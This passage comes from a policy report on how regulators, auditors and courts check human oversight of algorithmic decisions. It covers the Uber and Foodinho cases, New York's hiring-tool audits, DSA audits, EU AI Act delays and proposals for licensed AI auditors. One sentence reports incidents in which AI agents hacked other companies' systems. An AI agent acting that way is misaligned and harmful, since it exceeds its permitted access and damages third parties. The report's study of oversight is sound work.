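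Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. He prefers the broader reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. Under the narrow reading, if the company says that a human decided, drivers may need evidence that the human had no meaningful role, which the company holds, before they can get an explanation.

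### A fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for closing drivers' accounts automatically. CNIL, the French authority, cooperated in the investigation and explains the decision in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber had suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions.

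Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent removals and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's global turnover, and the fine was about 1.9% of that total.

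A French human rights organisation began the case in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. A Swiss group, PersonalData.io, had helped drivers seek data about the decisions. The complaint went from France to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, and a decision about conduct between 2018 and 2022 took six years. The Dutch authority said Uber had stopped the practice by then.

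The fine doesn't show that a regulator could prove rubber-stamping. It's easier to prove that no person was involved in a decision than that the person who confirmed it contributed nothing. If Uber had employed someone to click "confirm" on each removal, the authority would have had to investigate what that person knew, how long they had to decide and whether they ever disagreed.

A collective action against Uber may also test how far Article 22 reaches. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human involvement. Economists commissioned by the foundation analysed Dutch data that drivers had requested from Uber. They estimated that 48% of the drivers in the dataset had ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These are a claimant's preliminary estimates,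 but they show that workers can sometimes gather evidence about an algorithm by pooling their records.

### Inspectors in Italy

Italy's data protection authority has twice acted against Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the food-delivery platform Glovo. It didn't have to rely on what the company chose to show it.

The first decision, in 2021, concerned Foodinho's system for scoring couriers and another, called Jarvis, for allocating orders. The authority accepted that Foodinho needed automated decisions to carry out its contracts with couriers. But according to Garante Privacy, the authority's own summary, the company hadn't taken suitable measures to let couriers get a human to intervene, give their views or contest a decision. The authority fined Deliveroo's Italian company over similar problems the same year.

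The second investigation followed a courier's death during a delivery in 2022. Italian newspapers reported that the platform had afterwards sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The authority opened the case on its own initiative. It sent a specialised unit of the financial police to inspect the company in December 2022 and again in February and March 2023 (Garante Privacy, 2024). The inspectors collected documents and accessed databases. They returned in July 2023 after someone reported problems with the couriers' app.

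Italy's privacy authority fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* reports that couriers still had no way to get a human to intervene, and that deactivation messages didn't tell them they could contest the decision. The company said it would accept the corrective measures and pay a reduced fine, but asked for more time because the changes were technically complex. The authority gave it another 90 days, according to Centro Diritti Umani's *Business and human rights*.

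The authority found much the same gap in 2021 and in 2024. Its inspectors had enough access to discover the gap, but the first decision didn't close it, and the authority went back only because a courier had died. A regulator that finds weak human oversight will need to schedule a second inspection when it issues its first decision.

### What regulators now ask for

The Dutch authority published draft guidance on meaningful human intervention in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), its main requirement is that reviewers have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and use that authority when they should. Checking the second part takes more than assessing a reviewer's competence, because someone has to know which outputs were wrong.

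The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has come closest to recommending such a test. The ICO warns in its AI guidance that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they assessed its outputs, their decisions may legally count as solely automated. In its material for auditing organisations, it also suggests "mystery shopping", which, like seeding errors, means giving reviewers deliberately misleading data to see whether they disagree with the system. A UK law of 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement.

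Authorities have applied Article 22 to more decisions about credit, building on the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. PPC Land mentions an Austrian ruling against automated credit scoring in September 2025. It also mentions a Berlin court that upheld an order in August 2026 against a solar company that had run automated credit checks on customers before visiting them.

However, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. PPC Land reports that a company could then rely on a fully automated decision even if a human could make it instead. If the EU adopts this, some companies will have less reason to pretend that a human decided, but drivers will also have fewer chances to challenge such a pretence in court.

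### New York's bias audits

New York City chose paid auditors instead. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, such as the ranking tool. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

The audit measures how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains how. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest share to get an impact ratio, the same calculation that gave 75% for the shortlist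 of three women and four men.

US regulators use a ratio below 0.8 as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to reach 0.8, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has still complied.

The impact ratio calculated from scores can miss discrimination in who gets selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, the selection rates are 9% for men and 1% for women, a ratio of 0.11. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the required metrics for failing to reflect how employers use the tools.

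Missing data can have a similar effect. Say a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and rejects another 50 applicants whose sex the employer didn't record. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.6. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants with missing data, they found that tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8.

Even a flawless version of this audit would reveal nothing about human oversight, because it covers the tool's outputs but not what recruiters do with them. Recruiters could correct a biased ranking or make a fair one worse without changing the impact ratio. New York's experience is therefore evidence only about how paid audits work.

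### Staying outside the law by having a human

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. An employer that says its recruiters give more weight to their own reading of the CV can decide that the law doesn't apply.

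Employers can therefore use human involvement to avoid the audit, much as companies can use it to avoid Article 22. In Europe, an Uber driver could ask a court to test the company's account of human involvement. In New York, the employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and job applicants have no right to sue under the law. Two employers could use the same ranking tool in nearly the same way, but only the one that said its recruiters played a smaller role would need an audit.

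For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the results in autumn 2023. They searched as if they were applying for jobs and spent up to half an hour on each site.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
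| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, but the rest didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, may have sent notices only to applicants, or may have decided that the law didn't cover them. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the employer can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

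In the audits that employers did publish, only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8. The interviews and the withdrawn report are better explained by employers routinely hiding bad results than by nearly all the tools being fair, though they don't prove that employers did so.

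An honest auditor makes little difference if the client can withhold the report, and withholding a bad result could also be cheaper than publishing it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not publishing at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.5 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

Auditors also normally lack direct access to the model or its training data, as do employers, because employers usually rent the tools from software companies. The city has no authority over developers based elsewhere. Employers that use the same tool may also pool their data for an audit, which makes it harder to see what happened at any one employer. Five of the 18 reports that the students found duplicated others in the set.

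The pattern continued after the first year. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports, after hundreds of hours of searching. The audits covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The city kept no central collection of audits, and some employers posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, so the earlier results disappeared.

### The Comptroller checks the city

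New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. These weren't proven violations, and some may have been minor omissions. But because the material was the same, the difference is hard to attribute to chance or to changes over time.

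The department didn't have the usual motive for leniency, since the employers weren't paying it. The Comptroller attributed the missed problems to staff not using the department's own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office. Even an independent public agency can miss most of the problems if its staff don't know what to look for.

The Comptroller also tested the complaints system by calling the city's general helpline with questions about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. This was a serious weakness because the department relied mainly on complaints to learn about violations. A lack of complaints could have meant that employers were complying, that applicants knew nothing about the tools, or that calls were going to the wrong office.

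The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. A demonstration would show officials how a ranking appears on the screen, but officials would have to watch recruiters at work to see how they use it.

New York's law has faults, but it requires employers to publish their audits, which allowed researchers and the Comptroller to check them. It would be hard to check a notified body's assessment of the scan reader in the same way, because the body's staff are bound by professional secrecy.

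### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) uses paid audits on a much larger scale. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. They choose the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the same firm can't do the audits for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The platform has a month to say what it will do about any problems the auditor finds, and must later publish the report.

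These auditors have better access than New York's. The platform must give them all relevant data, let them into its premises and answer their questions. It also usually runs the algorithm and controls how people review the results, whereas the scan reader's provider and the hospital are separate organisations. An auditor can therefore examine the design and the reviewers' working conditions together, although the platform may hire many reviewers through contractors.

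One duty under the DSA is close to human oversight. When someone complains that a platform removed their post, suitably qualified staff must supervise the decision, and it can't be left entirely to software. An auditor could check this by reading the procedure and counting the staff, which is roughly the evidence that persuaded the first court in the Uber case. The auditor could also put wrongly removed test posts through the complaints process without telling the reviewers, and count how many they restored. This would be much safer than seeding errors in a hospital, because nobody would be hurt if a reviewer failed to restore a test post.

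The European Commission, which supervises these platforms, can investigate compliance with the same duties itself. In October 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users add explanations or evidence when appealing decisions on their content. If that is right, even competent reviewers with full authority could lack the information they need to recognise a mistake.

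### Can the Commission's findings show whether the auditors were right?

The DSA seems to offer a natural test of paid auditors, because an auditor and a public authority can both judge whether the same platform met the same duty. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts X had verified, that its ad archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. One could compare each finding with what X's auditors had concluded and count the disagreements.

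The result would be a poor measure of the auditors' work, partly because the Commission announced its preliminary findings before the first DSA audits came out. It opened its investigation in December 2023 and announced those findings in July 2024, and the audits followed in November 2024. An auditor that agreed with the Commission might have followed its lead. The FDA's agreement with its outside reviewers is weak evidence for the same reason when the FDA has already read their recommendations.

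An auditor covers all the platform's duties over a set period and aims for reasonable assurance, based on samples and the platform's internal controls. The platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The Commission, by contrast, can spend two years on a few suspected breaches and decide what an unclear legal term means. Before the Commission ruled on when a checkmark is deceptive, a careful auditor could reasonably have reached a different conclusion. An auditor who approved the same design after the ruling would have much less of an excuse.

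A disagreement would be more informative if it were about a fact the auditor could have checked, such as whether a search of the advertising archive returned the advertiser's name. Even then, the platform might have changed the archive between the two checks.

The Commission's methods suggest what an auditor might miss. It analysed internal documents and interviewed experts when investigating X, and used test purchases when investigating Temu, an online marketplace. In July 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Temu shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products, such as unsafe baby toys. It also criticised Temu's risk assessment for relying on general information about the industry instead of details about its marketplace. An auditor could have read that assessment and confirmed that it covered the right topics, but test purchases were a more direct way to check its accuracy.

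### What made each checker look?

The checkers in these cases differed in what they could see and in why they started looking.

| Checker | Why it looked | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam courts | Drivers sued | What each side submitted |
| Dutch data protection authority | A complaint on behalf of French drivers | Evidence from its own investigation |
| Italian data protection authority | A courier's death, then a report about the app | Documents and databases, during inspections |
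| New York's bias auditors | A yearly duty, if the employer accepts that it applies | Data from the employer or software company |
| New York City's department | Mainly complaints | Mostly the published audits |
| DSA auditors | A yearly duty | The platform's data, premises and staff |
| European Commission, under the DSA | Its own suspicions | Internal documents, expert interviews and test purchases |

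The authorities that examined whether human involvement was real mostly did so only after someone complained or got hurt. Auditors carried out yearly reviews without needing a complaint, but New York's law required them to test for bias rather than human involvement, and human review of complaints is only one of the dozens of duties they audit under the DSA.

Complaints also expose some kinds of failure much more easily than others. Uber's drivers knew that they had lost their accounts, could find others in the same position and had a union to help them, but they still needed years and several court cases. Rejected job applicants usually have none of these advantages. In a 2026 survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five people in the Netherlands didn't know they had a right to human intervention, so many wouldn't know what to ask for even if they suspected an algorithm. A regulator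 that relies on complaints could therefore take a long time to discover that recruiters were overseeing the ranking tool badly.

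## How ready is the EU to carry out its checks?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty to make human oversight effective. For hiring tools and other listed uses, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay mostly to the checking system, because technical standards, national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems before sale were all late. Companies faced a heavier burden than expected because they had to prepare without knowing what a checker would accept.

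| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force, and some existing notified bodies may start assessing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to listed uses, such as the ranking tool |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for those existing bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
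| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products, such as the scan reader |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for use by public authorities |

### Older systems can stay as they are

The new dates don't bring every system under the rules at once. If a provider sells the first unit of a scan reader in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model after August without an AI Act assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exemption covers the system's operators, which include deployers, so the Act wouldn't require a hospital using that model to assign competent overseers either. Medical device law would still apply.

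This gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged. Suppose a provider finds after launch that radiologists overlook the system's errors. If redesigning the display counts as a significant change, the provider has to go through the full assessment, which it could avoid by keeping the worse display.

Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, since their providers and deployers must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

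### One finished standard

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on providers' quality management systems, came out that month. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

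The finished standard should help a notified body judge whether a provider has sound procedures for testing and monitoring its products. The notified body will have to wait for the oversight standard for any guidance on how many errors a radiologist should catch, and that standard may not include a number either.

Late standards also create more work for notified bodies. If neither standards nor common specifications are ready by December 2027, every company selling face recognition will need an outside assessment at a time when few notified bodies are available.

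### Which countries have named their authorities?

Each member state needs a notifying authority, which designates notified bodies, and at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates systems after sale. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, tracks the appointments. On 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, it counted:

- nine states that had designated both kinds of authority, including Italy, Ireland and Denmark;
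- twelve that had got part of the way, for instance by drafting a law or appointing one of the two, including Germany, France, Spain and Poland;
- six that had appointed neither, including Austria, Belgium and Greece.

Other sources are more positive. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the international law firm CMS, concludes that all member states notified the Commission of their authorities. All 27 also have a published contact point, according to *Single Point of Contact*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

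The counts may measure different things, because a government can tell the Commission which bodies will do the work before its parliament has given them the powers. CMS notes that the German regulator's main role rested on a draft law. The Future of Life Institute's count is the better guide to whether an authority can act, but it is several months old, and some of the pending laws may have passed since June.

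Member states were still discussing the appointment of market surveillance authorities in the autumn, describing their experience of it among other topics at a meeting on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Commission can open a formal infringement procedure against a state that missed the deadline, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page.

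A country without a notifying authority can't designate a notified body to assess the scan reader. For the ranking tool, which doesn't need a notified body, a missing market surveillance authority is the bigger problem, because nobody else outside the company checks the tool's human oversight under the AI Act.

### Accreditation is not designation

At least two certifiers have already announced approval to assess biometric systems under the Act. In March 2026 DEKRA, a German inspection company, said it was the first organisation authorised to do so (Biometric Update, *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*). BSI (2026), a British certifier and standards organisation, announced a temporary accreditation for the same kind of work on 24 March.

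The Dutch Accreditation Council granted both accreditations, which formally confirm that the companies are competent to do the assessments but don't make them notified bodies. A notifying authority has to do that, and in June 2026 the Netherlands had only a draft law proposing which authorities would have that power.

The announcements therefore don't show whether any body had been designated under the AI Act by December 2026. *Article 35* requires the European Commission to publish a list of designated bodies and the activities each may carry out. A provider choosing an assessor should rely on that list rather than on a certifier's press release.

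Certifiers that got accredited early also took a commercial risk. DEKRA promoted its accreditation by pointing to the August 2026 deadline, which the EU then postponed. Providers now have less reason to pay for an assessment soon, and other certifiers may decide they can wait to seek accreditation.

Meanwhile, certifiers can sell private checks that need no designation. In October 2026 BSI launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). A company could buy one of these long before it needs a certificate under the Act. Customers could confuse the two, especially if the same firm issues both.

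### Existing notified bodies can start early

The amending regulation has a transitional rule for bodies that member states have already designated under product laws. A medical notified body, for example, can assess whether a scan reader meets the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight, before it is designated under the Act. It can do so only if the procedure for its existing designation also covered the Act's conditions on independence, integrity, competence and permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI and the Act's requirements.

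The staffing condition could be hard to meet. Authorities designated many medical notified bodies before the AI Act existed, so they are unlikely to have checked whether staff understood its rules on human oversight. The yearly reviews under medical device law may have checked this for some bodies. If authorities read the condition loosely, the rule will increase the number of assessors without guaranteeing that any of them has the right expertise.

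It's also unclear how long the arrangement lasts. The regulation's introductory text gives existing bodies this power for 18 months from 27 July 2026. The binding article requires them to apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028, but doesn't state that their power ends then. If it does, a body that applied on time but was still waiting for a decision would have to stop assessing AI about six months before the rules for regulated products apply, which could leave manufacturers with unfinished assessments. If it doesn't, the body could continue assessing AI while it waits.

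The rule helps companies selling face recognition only if their system is also a regulated product. Otherwise, their notified bodies need a designation under the AI Act from the start, and the deadline for their systems is eight months earlier than for regulated products.

### One application instead of two

To speed up designation, the European Union now lets a certifier apply once under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for a joint procedure. The authorities responsible for the two laws then cooperate on a single assessment. A certifier already working under several product laws needs only one AI Act designation for all of them, and can reuse documents from its earlier designations.

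By default, the authority that handles designations under the product law also runs the joint procedure. This could help countries that haven't appointed anyone under the AI Act, since they already have authorities for medical devices.

The regulation provides for "the same level of scrutiny" as before. That seems achievable for things like independence and insurance, which vary little between products. Reusing paperwork to show competence is riskier, because a file showing that a body can assess pacemakers is poor evidence that it can judge a trial of how radiologists respond to wrong AI outputs. A notifying authority could ask for more evidence, and a list of Commission guidelines published by IPEX, an information exchange for the EU's parliaments, includes guidance on the competences of these bodies. If that guidance mentioned experience with human-performance tests, authorities would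 have a clear basis for asking about it.

### The medical certifiers' warning

Team-NB, the European association of medical notified bodies, doubts that the extra year will be enough. In an undated statement written before the EU adopted the amending regulation, it argued that legislators had left almost two years largely unused. Designation could begin only once the necessary EU and national measures were in place, which it thought might be early 2027, leaving less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices. It predicted bottlenecks towards the deadline and "a failed implementation of the AI Act" for medical devices.

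Team-NB's members have a stake in the designation procedure because they would have to go through it themselves, and they earn fees from the assessments that follow. A forecast of bottlenecks supports the case for an easier procedure and more time. The adopted regulation has since provided the single application and a coding system for designations, so part of the preparation Team-NB was waiting for is done.

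The slow start of the 2017 medical device rules still suggests the warning is reasonable. If an authority accepted an AI Act application in February 2027 and took a year to decide, the new notified body could start in February 2028, six months before the rules apply to medical devices. If certification then took more than a year, as it usually did for medical devices in summer 2024, even the first manufacturer to apply would miss the deadline.

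The transitional rule could prevent much of this by letting existing bodies start now. But they can make little progress while the standards are unfinished, and Team-NB expects the delay to make each assessment more complicated. Manufacturers may also prefer to wait, because an early assessment could use criteria that the final standard contradicts.

### How many people work at the AI Office?

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By late September, the New York Times put the office's AI safety unit at about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Both figures count only the staff who examine the most capable general-purpose models. They give little indication of how many would check human oversight in the high-risk systems that the office also supervises.

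Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase its enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech article. The article predicts that, until then, companies will mostly need to worry about complaints rather than random audits. Relying on complaints would be a poor way to find failures of human oversight in hiring, where the people harmed rarely know enough to complain.

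The amending regulation requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources" but doesn't set a budget or a number of staff. The office can recover the cost of its work from companies that break the rules, although any fines go into the EU's general budget. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors, or borrow specialists from national authorities if those authorities agree. To investigate whether recruiters correct a biased ranking tool, for example, the office could hire psychologists for the case rather than keep a permanent team, but it would need enough money to pay them and someone on its own staff who could judge their work.

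### Too slow, or too demanding?

Critics disagree about what has gone wrong. According to Uuk, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, responded to incidents in which AI agents had hacked other companies' systems by saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU has only given itself more time.

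Both could be partly right, because a law can require too much of companies on paper while too few officials check what the companies do. Postponing the duties gives the authorities time to recruit, but they still have to decide what evidence of effective oversight to ask for.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said, though not in direct reply to Voss, that the EU will keep enforcing its rules. The AI Office had already begun to use its new powers by then. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

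All these requests went to developers of general-purpose models. They are evidence that the office can act quickly, but not that it is prepared to examine a scan reader or a ranking tool. Asking a company for information is also much easier than checking whether the answer is true. Three non-profits make this point about general-purpose models in an open letter supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the non-profits ask the EU to build its own capacity to verify those claims. Providers of ranking tools also assess themselves, so the same argument is relevant to human oversight.

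### Can anyone test the overseers?

The published figures don't show whether any of these bodies is recruiting people who can test human performance. The AI Office's staff counts aren't broken down by profession. The amending regulation's wording on staffing refers to "in-depth competences and technical expertise" but not to psychology or human factors, so an office could satisfy it by hiring only software engineers.

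*Art. 70 AI Act*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires national authorities to have adequate technical, financial and human resources. Many states are dividing the work among existing authorities. Ireland has designated 15 market surveillance authorities, and the Dutch draft law proposes ten. This is an advantage for human oversight, because a medicines agency already knows something about hospitals and a labour inspectorate knows something about employers. But if CMS is right that there are about 2,000 authorities across the EU, most of them will never have their own specialist in how people work with machines and would have to share a few.

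Testing human oversight takes a lot of staff time. If two specialists need four weeks to prepare, run and analyse a test with seeded errors at one hospital, a shared national team of six working 44 weeks a year could test 33 hospitals annually. That would be enough for a useful random sample in a small country, if the team had no other duties.

Authorities will get some information from deployers without visiting them. Certain deployers must assess a listed system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment includes a description of their human oversight measures, and they must send the results to the market surveillance authority. Uuk reports that the duty applies from 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is accepting comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027.

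If deployers had to report a measured detection rate in the template where one exists, authorities could use the answers to choose whom to inspect. If deployers only have to give a description, most will probably submit something reassuring. A hospital using the scan reader wouldn't have to complete the assessment either way, because the duty doesn't cover regulated products.

### No verdicts to judge yet

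The EU has been slow to set up its checking system, and designated checkers may be scarce when the rules begin to apply, but these delays are weak evidence about how well anyone will check. In June 2026 Cyprus was one of the nine countries with both authorities in place, having given both roles to a single commissioner. Spain had yet to appoint a notifying authority, but it has had a specialised AI agency since 2023, and in its guide the agency tells providers to build in a way to test overseers with forced errors. Spain's inspections might therefore be more demanding than Cyprus's.

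The first outside assessments of human oversight under the Act may come from medical notified bodies using the transitional rule, possibly before August 2028. To judge the quality of these assessments, someone would need to know what evidence the notified body asked for and whether radiologists using the system caught its errors. The certificate would show neither, and the assessors' duty of secrecy would prevent most outsiders from seeing the rest of the file.

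## How could agencies and private checkers divide the work?

The EU already splits the work: public authorities designate private assessors to check products before sale, and investigate products themselves afterwards. Recent proposals, most of them American, would split it differently. They mainly concern catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, so few would cover the AI a radiologist or recruiter uses. But their rules on who hires, pays and dismisses the checker could also be useful for verifying human oversight.

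### Competing private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, want governments to set the goals of regulation and let private regulators work out how to meet them. They proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would license the private regulators, which could be businesses or non-profits, and each AI company would choose one and pay for its services. A regulator could lose its licence if the results fell short of the government's goals.

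One goal could be that radiologists catch at least 80% of the errors made by an AI scan reader. One private regulator might then require a second reader for doubtful scans, while another might limit the number of scans per hour. These rules could bind the hospital only if the law required deployers, as well as providers, to hire a regulator, or let the provider's regulator impose conditions on deployers.

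Companies would choose and pay their regulator, much as PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, so regulators could attract clients by being lenient. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat that a lenient regulator could lose its licence. For the threat to work, the government has to find out for itself whether radiologists catch 80% of the errors. It would still need people who can test human oversight, though perhaps only enough to test a sample.

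*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model to study how governments should reward these regulators. Rewarding them only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, because companies adapt to how closely regulators check them, and regulators then have little reason to improve their methods. In the model, it works better to reward regulators by default and withhold the reward if they miss something they should have caught. This approach depends on someone discovering what they missed.

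A related proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge private regulators by the number of harmful incidents their clients cause. This would be a poor measure of human oversight in hiring, where a low count might only mean nobody had noticed the errors. Its ideas for preventing industry capture would transfer better. They include making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the regulator's board, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background.

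### What US states have done

California has gone furthest with SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By January 2028, a state agency must take steps to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Each organization must report to the agency and the legislature every year.

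The law's official summary covers AI systems as well as models, so a verification organisation could examine a ranking tool. But the summary mentions no duty to hire one, and doesn't specify who would choose or pay it for a particular job. Under an early draft, if someone sued over harm from a certified system, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise. That would have given developers good reason to get certified and to look for a lenient certifier. The summary of the final law includes no such presumption.

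The Illinois legislature has passed a bill requiring independent audits of developers of the most capable models, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) only orders a study of whether verification organisations are feasible.

### Audits of the leading AI developers

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that promotes audits of the leading developers, in January 2026. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees. AVERI hopes that business customers and insurers will demand audits even without a law requiring them.

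*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper led by AVERI, proposes a market of for-profit and non-profit private auditors, so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies "grading their own homework" or on governments having enough expertise. The auditors would get secure access to confidential information and check the developer's claims about safety and security. The paper also recommends that they examine how the company makes safety decisions and uses AI internally, not only its released products. An auditor could therefore check how a developer's engineers oversee its AI agents, but not how a hospital's radiologists oversee an AI tool that reads scans.

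OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The promise is part of a non-binding accord with the Trump administration (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

With so few companies, a government could also do the checks itself, and its staff wouldn't depend on the developers for fees. Checking thousands of hospitals and employers would be much harder, because no agency could visit them all every year.

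### The federal drafts

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which went to committee in July 2026, sets out in detail how licensed checkers could work. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Several of its rules deal with problems that have come up in other kinds of audit:

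- The checker sends each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't bury a bad one, as employers in New York could.
- The department can order another assessment to see whether it reproduces the findings, which is a form of back-check.
- The checker loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.
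- Congress's audit office reports every year on whether the checkers are independent of the AI industry.

The bill bars developers from making payment for a separate yearly audit depend on the result. But it leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed checkers to the department. The developer still picks its checker and seems free to switch to another licensed one.

The bill would also protect licensed checkers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Such a rule would have shielded TÜV from most patients' lawsuits. A checker would still have some reason to be careful, because it could lose its licence and most of its income. But that threat depends on the department's willingness to revoke licences, whereas victims can sue even if the government would rather not act.

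Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes the bill because competing checkers can improve their methods without a new law. But the bill wouldn't cover how a hospital or an employer uses AI. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states would remain free to regulate how organisations use AI.

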